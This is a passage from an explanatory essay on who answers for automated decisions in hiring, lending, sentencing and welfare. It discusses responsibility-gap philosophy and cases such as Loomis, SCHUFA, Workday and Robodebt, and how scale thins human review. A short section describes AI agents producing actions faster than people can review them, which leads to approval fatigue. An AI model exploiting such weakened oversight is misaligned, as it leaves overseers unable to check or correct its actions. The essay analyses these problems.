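Matthias partly accepts this. He says in a note that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without adequate warning of their dangers, but he treats this as a separate question and adds that there may be no safer alternative. Employers do have alternatives, such as checking a sample of rejections or giving recruiters more time, so his exception covers much of what can go wrong in hiring.

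The claim that makers lack control is also weaker for most hiring and lending software than for his lift. The lift keeps learning while people use it, so its behaviour changes after the manufacturer has tested it. A screening model that no longer changes after training gives the same application the same score every time. Its vendor could test it on charity workers' applications before selling it and discover that it scores them badly, even if the vendor did not understand why. Rule-based systems like the German banks' traffic light are even easier to check, because anyone with access can read the rules.

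The step about the machine is the least controversial. Van Oosterum cites the view that blame is fitting only for someone who can feel guilt, which software presumably cannot. Some philosophers disagree. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, mentions Christian List's suggestion that some AI systems could bear responsibility in much the way organisations do. Holding the screening software responsible would do little for Maria, because it has no money to compensate her with.

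### Four kinds of gap

Matthias's argument is mainly about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI can also leave people without explanations or weaken their sense of duty. They distinguish four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | No one could have predicted or prevented a crash involving an automated car |
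| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their own decision | A doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | A welfare agency relies on a contractor that won't disclose why its software failed |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | A manager sincerely believes that her product's effects on users are not her concern |

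Each gap can occur without the others. For example, keeping the calculation behind a COMPAS score secret creates a gap in public accountability even if the developer understands the calculation perfectly, and would do so even if the software had never learned from data.

The gaps also have different remedies. Software that explains its scores could help a recruiter answer Maria's questions, but would not make the head of recruitment care about wrongly rejected applicants. Strict liability could get Maria compensation without an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore criticise attempts to solve the whole problem with better technology or new liability rules alone. They propose designing the software and the organisation around it so that the system responds to the relevant people's reasons and suits their abilities. They call this "meaningful human control", which a recruiter with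 72 seconds per applicant does not have.

They give several reasons to care about gaps in blame. People who can always excuse themselves have less incentive to be careful, and victims are less likely to be compensated. People who have no one to direct their anger at may also feel helpless or look for a scapegoat.

### Many hands and hidden fault

It is often hard to say who is responsible even when someone is. In the problem of many hands, several people contribute to a harm and it is hard to determine how much each is at fault. Suppose Maria should have scored 0.56 and the threshold is 0.50. The vendor carelessly mislabels charity work in its training data, which lowers her score by 0.04. The employer carelessly uses an old job description, which lowers it by another 0.04. She scores 0.48 and is rejected. Either mistake alone would have left her at 0.52, so both organisations can truthfully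 say that their own mistake was not enough to reject her.

Bureaucracies could leave no one responsible for a decision long before they used AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say AI makes this problem worse by adding developers, data suppliers and contractors to the people involved. A citizen harmed by bad data may not know which organisation to approach.

In other cases someone is clearly at fault, but others can't find out who. Danaher discusses "agency laundering", Rubel, Castro and Pham's term for obscuring one's responsibility by handing a decision to something or someone else. Their example is Facebook, whose automated system let advertisers target antisemitic groups. The company promised to change its practices but, on their account, denied responsibility for what had happened, citing the system's complexity. They reply that Facebook controlled how it used the system and made money from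 the advertisements.

One way to separate these problems is to ask what investigators would find if they knew everything each person did and could have known. If someone had concealed their fault, the investigators would see it. In a case of many hands, they would find several people partly at fault, though they might still disagree about how to divide the blame. They would find no one at fault only in a true responsibility gap. Secret models and missing records make many cases look like true gaps when they are not.

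*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes dividing it into "epistemic responsibility gaps", which are problems of knowledge, and "control misalignments", which are problems of control. Both could arise in Maria's case. The vendor's secrecy might prevent her from learning who was at fault, and the recruiter formally makes the decision but has no say over the time available to make it.

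### Responsibility for using the software

Several philosophers deny that AI creates a responsibility gap, or that the gap is worrying. Daniel Tigard takes the strongest position in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. As Danaher summarises his argument, if we can trace responsibility for a harm to a person, there is no gap, and if we cannot, no one is a fitting target for blame, so it is a mistake to demand one and nothing is missing.

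This shows that people should not insist on blaming someone for every harm, but something may still be missing when no one can be blamed. Maria might reasonably want an explanation or compensation. She might also object that the employer chose a procedure that would leave no one answerable for her rejection.

Other sceptics trace responsibility to the decision to use the machine. One argument about autonomous weapons is that a commander who cannot choose whom a weapon will hit still controls whether the harm can occur, provided that leaving the weapon behind would avoid the risk. A thesis by Porter similarly traces responsibility for unforeseen harms to the people who decided to delegate. On this view, Maria's employer is responsible for choosing the software, even though the employer could not predict her score.

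However, an employer that stops using the software still risks rejecting qualified people, because recruiters do so too. Suppose recruiters working alone would reject 10% of qualified applicants and the software rejects 5%. The employer is responsible for choosing the software, in the sense that it must be able to justify the choice, but it may not be to blame for that choice, even if a recruiter would have accepted Maria.

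According to Champagne's *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), Peter Königs holds that careless, reckless or malicious makers and operators remain blameworthy however autonomous the machine is. He thinks responsibility gaps can arise only when no one behaved in these ways, and that we need not worry much about them. Simpson and Müller similarly point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. They would accept the same for AI if it reduces overall risk, keeps the risk to each person as low as possible, and fails as rarely as current technology allows.

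Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes we know what counts as reasonable care with AI, which is the hardest question. Engineers have established standards for bridges, but may not have comparable ones for systems whose behaviour depends on developers, data suppliers and users. This is a good reason not to treat the matter as settled, but it doesn't rule out a standard, and some failures are obvious without one. A vendor that never checks whether its model works for people from outside commercial firms has probably not taken reasonable care.

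Champagne argues against Königs that a manufacturer cannot "foresee and limit" what a truly autonomous machine does, so it is unfair to call the manufacturer careless when the machine does harm. But he applies this only to machines with something like free will, and says a machine is not truly autonomous if its manufacturer had some input into what it did. A screening model is not autonomous by that test, because the vendor chose its data and its target. The objection therefore does little to weaken Königs's view of hiring software.

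Champagne also argues that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, just as a calamity is, because responsibility is valuable and a gap is a lack of it. Even if he is right about the word, the definition doesn't establish how serious the problem is. A gap that remains after everyone has taken reasonable care may matter less than the mistakes that automation prevents.

He suggests that before companies release their machines, they should publicly accept the consequences of what the machines do. An employer could promise that a named manager will explain every automated rejection and correct mistakes. Maria would then know who owes her an explanation, although agreeing to take the blame does not make the manager guilty of anything.

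Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, argue that the debate reflects older disputes about responsibility. For example, people already disagree about whether two equally careless drivers deserve equal blame if only one of them hits someone. Their answers will affect whether they blame a vendor whose untested model happens to reject Maria more than one whose untested model happens to harm no one.

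### Gaps that may be welcome

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are good because they can spare people from making tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one of them unmet. Doctors who had too few ventilators early in the COVID-19 pandemic faced such choices. People who make these decisions may suffer guilt and unfair blame. If a machine decides instead, no one has to bear that burden, provided that others do not then insist on holding someone responsible.

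One objection is that someone is still responsible for choosing to let a machine decide. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that people who delegate a decision lose none of their responsibility for the outcome. Danaher replies that the choice to delegate and the decision the machine makes can deserve different judgements. A hospital might have excellent reasons to use a reliable system to divide its budget, even though any division will leave some patients worse off.

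Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues instead that in war the moral burden must remain with the people who decide when and how to use force. Commanders still carry that burden if they avoid AI, since they may also act wrongly by refusing a system that could reasonably reduce civilian harm.

Danaher's argument does not excuse Maria's rejection, because an error about someone's qualifications is not a tragic choice. His argument fits better if she and another applicant are equally good and only one interview place is left. Even then, the employer could draw lots. Danaher accepts that lotteries are suitable for evenly balanced cases, but prefers a machine for decisions that require weighing many different considerations.

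Danaher also limits his argument to systems that people have good reason to consider reliable, and warns that too much delegation could weaken our ability to make moral decisions. To avoid blame, an employer might describe ordinary screening as a tragic choice. Danaher answers that, before delegating anything, organisations should openly discuss whether the choice really is tragic.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

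People rushing to fill a responsibility gap can blame the wrong person. In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She wrote that a human in a complex automated system may become the component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the system fails, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. This can happen by accident or by design.

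The recruiter who rejected Maria is in this position. The record shows the recruiter's name beside the decision, but someone else chose the software, the threshold and the time limit. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) find in *Computer Says No* that staff in many organisations often remain responsible for decisions after their employer introduces an algorithm, although they had no say in whether to use it. Their employer also expects them to work faster while checking recommendations they may only partly understand.

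Green worries that a nominal reviewer helps organisations avoid blame, and here the recruiter's signature makes the mistake look like one person's carelessness. Adensamer and colleagues developed guidelines and a digital tool to help organisations work out who is responsible for what when they introduce such a system. An organisation that does this in advance might find that the person who must approve each decision has no power to change how the system works.

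The person closest to an automated decision can deserve part of the blame and still take blame that belongs to others. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the back-up driver with negligent homicide but did not charge the company. Van Oosterum thinks the driver and the company were both arguably responsible, because the driver was not paying attention and the car's software did not allow for people crossing the road illegally.

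A recruiter who knows that 72 seconds is too short to check an application may also have a smaller duty to tell the head of recruitment, unless speaking up would put their job at risk. Failing to do so may deserve some criticism, but much less than setting the time limit.

### Who should answer for Maria's rejection

The answer depends on facts that the description of Maria's case left open:

| What happened | Who is to blame |
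|---|---|
| The vendor's tests showed that the model underrated charity workers, but it did not tell the employer | The vendor |
| The vendor warned the employer, but the head of recruitment left no time for checks | The head of recruitment |
| The vendor and the employer each made a careless mistake, and neither mistake alone would have led to her rejection | Both, in shares that are hard to determine |
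| The recruiter had enough time to read her CV and did not bother | The recruiter |
| Everyone tested and checked the system with reasonable care, but an unusual combination of details lowered her score | No one |

Matthias's argument is most persuasive in the last of these situations. It is much less persuasive when the recruiter had no time to check, because the head of recruitment, not a learning machine, set the time limit and could have predicted that the recruiter would miss mistakes. Unless there was a good reason for the limit, such as evidence that longer checks would not help, the head of recruitment is at least partly to blame.

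Even if no one is to blame, the employer owes Maria an explanation, because it chose how to decide on her application. Königs and Danaher can both accept this, since neither position requires saying that a blameless employer may ignore her. The liability rules determine whether anyone should pay her, and strict liability could require compensation without a finding of fault. If the job is still open, the employer can also read her CV and reconsider her application, which may matter more to Maria than knowing whom to blame.

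## Who has been held answerable for automated decisions

Maria's case is invented, but courts and public inquiries have dealt with real ones. They rarely decide who is to blame overall. A court hearing a criminal appeal decides whether a sentence is lawful, for instance, and a corruption inquiry investigates whether particular officials acted dishonestly. A person can win or lose such a case without learning who caused the mistake.

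### A secret score in a Wisconsin sentence

In 2013, a Wisconsin court convicted Eric Loomis of fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, charges that arose from a drive-by shooting. The judge explicitly relied on Loomis's COMPAS risk assessments in sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision, according to *Supervising Automated Decisions*.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected Loomis's arguments that he could not check a secret formula, that a sentence based on group statistics was not an individual one, and that COMPAS should not take gender into account. The court considered it enough that outside studies had verified the accuracy of the scores and that Loomis could see his own answers and results. It also held that a tool would misclassify both men and women if it ignored the difference in their reoffending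 rates.

The court held that a score must not be "the determinative factor" in a sentence, though a judge may use it alongside other evidence and should feel free to disagree with it. Judges must also receive a written warning about the tool's possible shortcomings. Loomis lost because the trial judge had said that other factors supported the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

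The ruling makes the judge answerable for the sentence without giving the judge a way to examine the score. Suppose a judge adds a year because of a defendant's juvenile record, and COMPAS has already raised the score for the same reason. The record then counts twice, and the judge can't know it. *Supervising Automated Decisions* argues that no one can weigh a score properly without knowing the reasons for it. Good test results justify giving even an unexplained score some weight in general, as a defender of the ruling could argue, but they don't help a judge decide when to depart from one.

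It is also hard to tell whether a score was determinative. If Loomis would have received four years without COMPAS, the score accounted for a third of his prison term, although other evidence supported the rest. The written warning may not help much either, since a warning did not improve people's choices in Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment.

### When a credit score counts as the decision

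The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar division of labour in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from Schufa, the German credit agency. Schufa told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and lenders made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected the applicant's complaint, and the applicant went to court.

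EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The judges wanted to avoid a gap in legal protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from Schufa, because Schufa had not refused the loan. The lender could not provide one either, because it generally didn't know how Schufa had calculated the score. The gap existed because two companies had split the work, so the court could close it by treating Schufa's scoring as a decision.

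The court did not specify how closely a lender must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on that score. At the German banks described earlier, the Schufa score is only one input, so the automated decision there may be the bank's red light rather than the score. The court left the German court to decide whether national law validly permitted this kind of scoring, but expressed serious doubts that it did.

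In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the same court decided in February 2025 what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the assessor had used the customer's personal data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be. The German bank customer living on severance pay, for example, would have known what to dispute if the bank had told him that its software had recorded his income as zero.

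A company that claims its method is a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The Wisconsin court gave Loomis no comparable way to have the COMPAS formula examined.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law makes lenders responsible for explaining why they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, a lender must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored. The rule makes no exception for models the lender cannot interpret.

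These reasons may still not tell the applicant much. The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender to disclose a factor such as the age of a car even if its connection with repayment is unclear. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, which is less than the Austrian customer is entitled to.

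When a lender refuses a loan based on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender's notice to say that the credit agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. In Europe, Schufa similarly argued that it did not make the lending decision, but it lost. Under both systems the applicant can ask someone for an explanation, but receiving one does not entitle them to the loan.

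### Whether a software vendor can be liable for rejections

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used recruitment software from Workday. American employers have no general duty to tell applicants why they rejected them, so he had little information about their reasons. According to the Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, one rejection came at about 1:30 on a weekend morning, which made him think that no human had read his application. The timing suggests automation, but it does not show that the software was wrong or discriminated against him.

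In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday. American discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and in *Mobley v. Workday* he argued that they also covered Workday because it acted as the employers' agent. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed that argument to proceed but ruled that Workday was not an employment agency. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* reports that she also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

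The remaining claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Lawyers discussing the case in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* note that a 2025 executive order turned the federal government against this theory, but that private plaintiffs still use it.

If the agent theory succeeds, an employer and its vendor could both be liable, and neither could avoid liability by blaming the other. So far, Lin has decided only that the allegations, if true, are enough for the claim to go ahead. Workday denies them. It told ITPro that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process" (*'The claims in the suit are false'*). The ICO found in the UK that employers do not always use their tools in the way they describe, so a court would need to look at what each employer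 did with Workday's results.

Much of the dispute since then has been about whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people to join the age discrimination claim together, and more than 15,000 have done so, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed even for jobs and applicants outside the state. The applicants had alleged that Workday designed, trained and operated the software from its California headquarters, Duane Morris explains. She also let a claim proceed that the software uses indirect signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment.

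In September the applicants asked her to certify wider groups based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age group. It argues that each employer configures and uses the software differently, and that there is no proof its tools assessed most of the applications. The applicants say the tools apply the same screening logic across employers. Even if they are right, a single total for all of Workday's customers could hide disparities in particular jobs, as pymetrics's combined figures did.

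Lin plans to hold a hearing in March 2027, according to *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* (Boursorama). As of mid-November 2026, she had not ruled on either request, and no court had found that Workday discriminated against anyone. If she breaks up the age group, its members could still sue individually, but the applicants argue that the cost and complexity of the case make that unrealistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). The procedural ruling may therefore determine whether most of them ever get a decision on their claims.

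### Officials who follow the system

The law can also object to deference itself when the person deferring is a public official. In the UK, a court conducting judicial review asks whether an official made a decision lawfully, which is different from asking whether it was the best decision. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, identify several existing rules that an official might break by simply following a system:

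- An official must take account of the relevant considerations. One who looks only at a risk score may miss something else that ought to affect the decision.
- An official must not "fetter" their discretion, which means giving up the freedom to decide a case differently.
- An official must make reasonable enquiries. Relying on a score may not be enough if the official has not learned the basic facts of the case.

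The rule against fettering discretion is much older than this kind of software. In a 1970 case that Kazim and Tomlinson cite, the housing minister had refused a company permission to extract gravel from farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because he had in effect let a colleague decide. An official who always follows a risk score has a similar problem. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, by Zerilli and colleagues, adds that an official who defers to a third party's software may be improperly delegating the decision to its developers.

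Courts had not yet applied these rules to automation bias when Kazim and Tomlinson wrote. Some cases would be simple, because a person who can show that an official ignored an important fact need not prove that software was the reason. Proving that officials had become too dependent on a system would be much harder. Kazim and Tomlinson expect the best evidence to be records of how often officials depart from the system's prompts, but governments may not collect or publish these records.

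Even good records could mislead a court. In the Dane County trial, the judge usually agreed with the PSA's recommendations to release someone, but did so almost as often without seeing them. A court might mistake that agreement for deference unless it had some idea of what officials would have decided on their own.

If a claim succeeds, the court usually cancels the decision, and the official then has to make it again. The official can reach the same result if they consider the case properly this time. The person gets a real decision, but the court does not have to say who was to blame for the first one.

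### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their income. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$13,000, an average of A$500 over 26 fortnights. The software's calculation would therefore make it look as if she had earned A$500 a fortnight while on benefits, although she had truthfully reported no earnings. She would then have to prove that she did not owe the money.

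In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people under its Robodebt scheme, or roughly A$4,100 each. It had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures appear in The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*. A number of suicides have been linked to the scheme, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*.

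The government had announced in 2020 that it would refund the money. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, Murphy then approved a settlement that also required the government to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, and to stop pursuing the invalid debts. The settlement did not establish which people were at fault.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, examined that question. In its 2023 report, it found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister when the scheme began and later prime minister, had failed to make sure that the proposal was lawful and that Cabinet understood it. Morrison rejected the criticism. In a sealed chapter, the commission referred individuals to several bodies, including the police and the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC).

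The NACC received referrals for six people, including Morrison, and at first declined to investigate. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reports that the NACC said it could not impose sanctions and that the Royal Commission had already examined the six people's conduct thoroughly. The NACC opened an investigation in April 2025 and published its findings in March 2026.

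According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct. In 2015 Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials from another department who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and in 2017 Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. The NACC found that the other four had not acted corruptly. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC attributed Morrison's failure to realise that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in federal departments. This is compatible with the Royal Commission's criticism, since a minister can fail in his duties without being corrupt.

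The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because it had too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The inquiry's power to question people helped establish what had happened, but important admissions the two made to its investigators were not admissible in criminal proceedings. The government had taken A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account, and she called the decision not to refer them "grossly disappointing" in Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

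The Royal Commission's evidence led the victims' lawyers to appeal in 2024 against the earlier settlement and pursue a claim of misfeasance in public office, which concerns officials who knowingly or recklessly act unlawfully. The government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, and the Federal Court approved this on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Because the claim was settled without a trial, the court did not have to decide whether any particular official was liable.

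### True gaps or slow answers

Anyone who understood Robodebt's income averaging could foresee that it would produce false debts for people with irregular incomes, and the software did not learn or behave unpredictably. The scheme was therefore not a true responsibility gap. More than ten years after it began, investigators identified two officials who had misled others. The compensation came from public funds.

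Blame is less clear in the other cases. Loomis did not establish that his score was wrong, so there was no proven mistake to answer for. He had no explanation of the score, and the Wisconsin court decided that he could do without one. In *SCHUFA*, the explanation was missing because of how the law defined a decision, and a new interpretation could supply it. The Workday case may show whether a vendor that screens for many employers has to answer for the results, but after more than three years the court has not reached that question.

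These cases fit the view that someone is usually responsible for an automated decision, even if that responsibility is hard to establish. Champagne and Königs could both accept that view, because none of the cases involved a learning system that failed unforeseeably after everyone had taken reasonable care. For the same reason, the cases do not refute Matthias's argument that such failures leave no one to blame.

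They also can't show how common such failures are, because people are more likely to sue when they suspect someone is at fault and can find out enough to make a claim. Boursorama reports that, according to experts, one possible reason for the small number of lawsuits over AI hiring tools is that many applicants do not know employers use them.

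## Whether scale makes these problems worse

Robodebt applied one mistaken calculation to about 433,000 people. Officials working through paper files would also have made mistakes, but probably not all the same one. This worry is central to Cathy O'Neil's 2016 critique of algorithms. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* quotes her claim that scale turns harmful algorithms "from local nuisances into tsunami forces". Whether she is right depends on which kind of scale is growing and how we count the harm.

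### Four senses of scale

Automation can grow in four ways. An organisation can automate more decisions (volume), and one system can cover a larger share of a field (coverage). Software can also carry out more steps without a person (autonomy), and people can rely on it for more years (duration). Each can grow without the others. For example, a vendor might supply every employer in a small industry but handle few job applications.

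Each of the four concerns should depend mainly on one kind of scale:

| Concern | Kind of scale | How it could make the concern worse |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Volume | Reviewers have less time to check each case |
| Skill loss | Duration | Staff go longer without practice, and people who never had the skill replace those who retire |
| Homogenisation | Coverage | More employers, lenders or courts repeat the same errors |
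| Responsibility gaps | Autonomy | At fewer steps does anyone know what is happening and have the power to change it |

Volume alone shouldn't increase homogenisation. If an employer runs its own model on ten times as many applicants, other employers' decisions don't become any more similar to that employer's.

Automation bias may also grow the longer people use AI. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people came to rely more on AI that gave them direct answers. When the AI later made mistakes, they were worse at detecting even obvious ones. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

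Autonomy can increase automation bias too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal, such as editing files or making payments. The user has to approve these actions, but the agent produces them faster than anyone can properly review them. This can lead to "approval fatigue", in which people keep approving actions but stop paying close attention.

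### A larger total or a higher rate

Suppose a lender automates 10,000 decisions a year and 5% are wrong. It then expands to 100,000 decisions a year with a system that is wrong 2% of the time. The number of errors rises from 500 to 2,000, although each applicant is less likely to suffer one. The total harm has grown without amplification, which would mean more harm per decision.

The larger total still matters to a complaints office that can handle only 500 cases a year. But it does not mean that automation made things worse, because the other 90,000 people would otherwise have received a decision from someone else, or no decision at all. If loan officers had decided those 90,000 cases and got 8% wrong, they would have made 7,200 errors, compared with the software's 1,800.

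Amplification can also mean that each error does more damage. Coverage is most likely to amplify problems in this way, because a wrong refusal harms the applicant more when every other lender uses the same score.

### Ten times as many files

A higher volume of decisions can raise the error rate by overwhelming human reviewers. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and 5% are wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of the 500 errors, so 200 remain, or 2% of decisions. The organisation then makes 100,000 decisions with the same software and the same number of staff. If the reviewers now catch only 10% of the 5,000 errors, 4,500 remain, or 4.5% of decisions. Each person's chance of a wrong decision has more than doubled.

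The 60% and 10% are assumptions, but the 10% is plausible. Reviewers who kept to their old pace would have time for only one case in ten, and they would catch 60% of the errors in those cases, or 6% of all errors.

A quick look at every case might work better. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model that checked AI-written drafts by looking up lines in companies' statements. The model caught none of the planted errors without look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. If cutting human reviewers' effort to a ninth reduced their accuracy in the same proportion, their catch rate in the example would fall from 60% to about 19%, and 4% of decisions would still be wrong. The experiment used only 25 faulty drafts for each number of look-ups, and people may respond differently.

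Reviewers may miss 60% of errors even when they have time. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings. Even when they recognised a problem, they often left their own ratings unchanged. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of planted errors.

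The organisation can avoid this kind of amplification by hiring reviewers as volume grows. It could also give its existing reviewers the cases most likely to be wrong. If the software could pick out a tenth of cases that contained half the errors, reviewers working at their old pace would catch 30% of all errors, and 3.5% of decisions would be wrong, still more than the original 2%.

### When errors are rare

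In this example, errors are equally common before and after the expansion, so reviewers catch fewer only because they are short of time. More accurate software creates a different problem because it makes errors rarer, and people tend to miss things they rarely see (the low-prevalence effect).

Most of the evidence comes from visual searches. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that making targets rarer can raise the share people miss from 10% to 30–40%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which reducing the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

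When targets are rare, people seem to remain about as good at telling them from other objects. The main change is that they want more evidence before they report one, and they may also stop searching sooner. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention.

The effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including working in pairs and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that helped was inserting short periods in which targets were common and people were told whether they were right, but this also increased false alarms.

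That result offers some support for planting known errors among a reviewer's cases, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection compared with double screening.

Feedback can also backfire when errors are rare. In several studies that Caruso and colleagues discuss, people who learned after each case whether they were right became more reluctant to report rare targets, likely because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. A recruiter who receives accurate feedback might learn that the software is nearly always right, and then miss the exceptions.

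Reading a job application differs from searching an image, so the effect may not be the same size. But in *Counting the Bandages*, halving the error rate stated to the AI reviewer reduced its checking by about 1.5 look-ups per draft.

Some reduction in checking makes sense. The experiment's instructions counted each look-up as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours (600 minutes). Checking all nine lines therefore took 27 minutes, which was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27/600). An employer could do the same calculation for job applications, but would probably leave out the harm to the people it wrongly rejected.

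### A company that doubled its output of code

Programming provides the best available record of what happens when output grows faster than review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. Ten months later, the average developer was producing 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

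The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Human review became less common and less thorough:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
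| Pull requests merged into the code | 91% | 85% |

The share of pull requests that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%, but the total grew so much that they commented on about 1.7 times as many as before. The number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

Reversals of earlier changes, a sign that something had gone wrong, did not rise as a share of pull requests. After AI-written changes, developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. Errors therefore did not visibly jump when volume tripled and human review became thinner, which is evidence that catch rates do not always collapse as they do in the worked example.

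The AI-written code may have been as good as the developers' own, automated review may have caught defects that people no longer caught, or human review may never have caught many defects. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

It also can't show that quality was maintained. He and colleagues point out that a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality if reviewers have become more lenient, and that counting reversals misses many defects, service failures and problems that make code harder to maintain. The merge rate was also not completely steady, since the share of pull requests that failed to merge rose from 9% to 15%. The company was an unusually favourable case, with generous AI budgets and many new projects.

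Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the review rate in 332 active projects was 3 to 12 percentage points lower for AI-written code, but the gap was inconsistent when the researchers weighted the data by contributor.

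Employers would notice a decline in quality less easily than software companies do. Faulty code may fail a test, but employers don't see how the applicants they rejected would have performed, so wrongful rejections stay hidden (the selective labels problem).

### Errors that happen together

Coverage has a different effect on errors. It can make them happen together without making them more common on average. If *n* decisions each have a chance *p* of being wrong, and the correlation between any two errors is *ρ*, the standard deviation of the overall error rate is

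√( [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] )

Here *ρ* is the correlation between errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if all the decisions are right or wrong together. With 10,000 decisions and a 5% chance of error in each, the average is 500 errors whatever the value of *ρ*. The standard deviation of the error rate is about 0.2 percentage points if errors are independent and about 6.9 points if *ρ* is 0.1.

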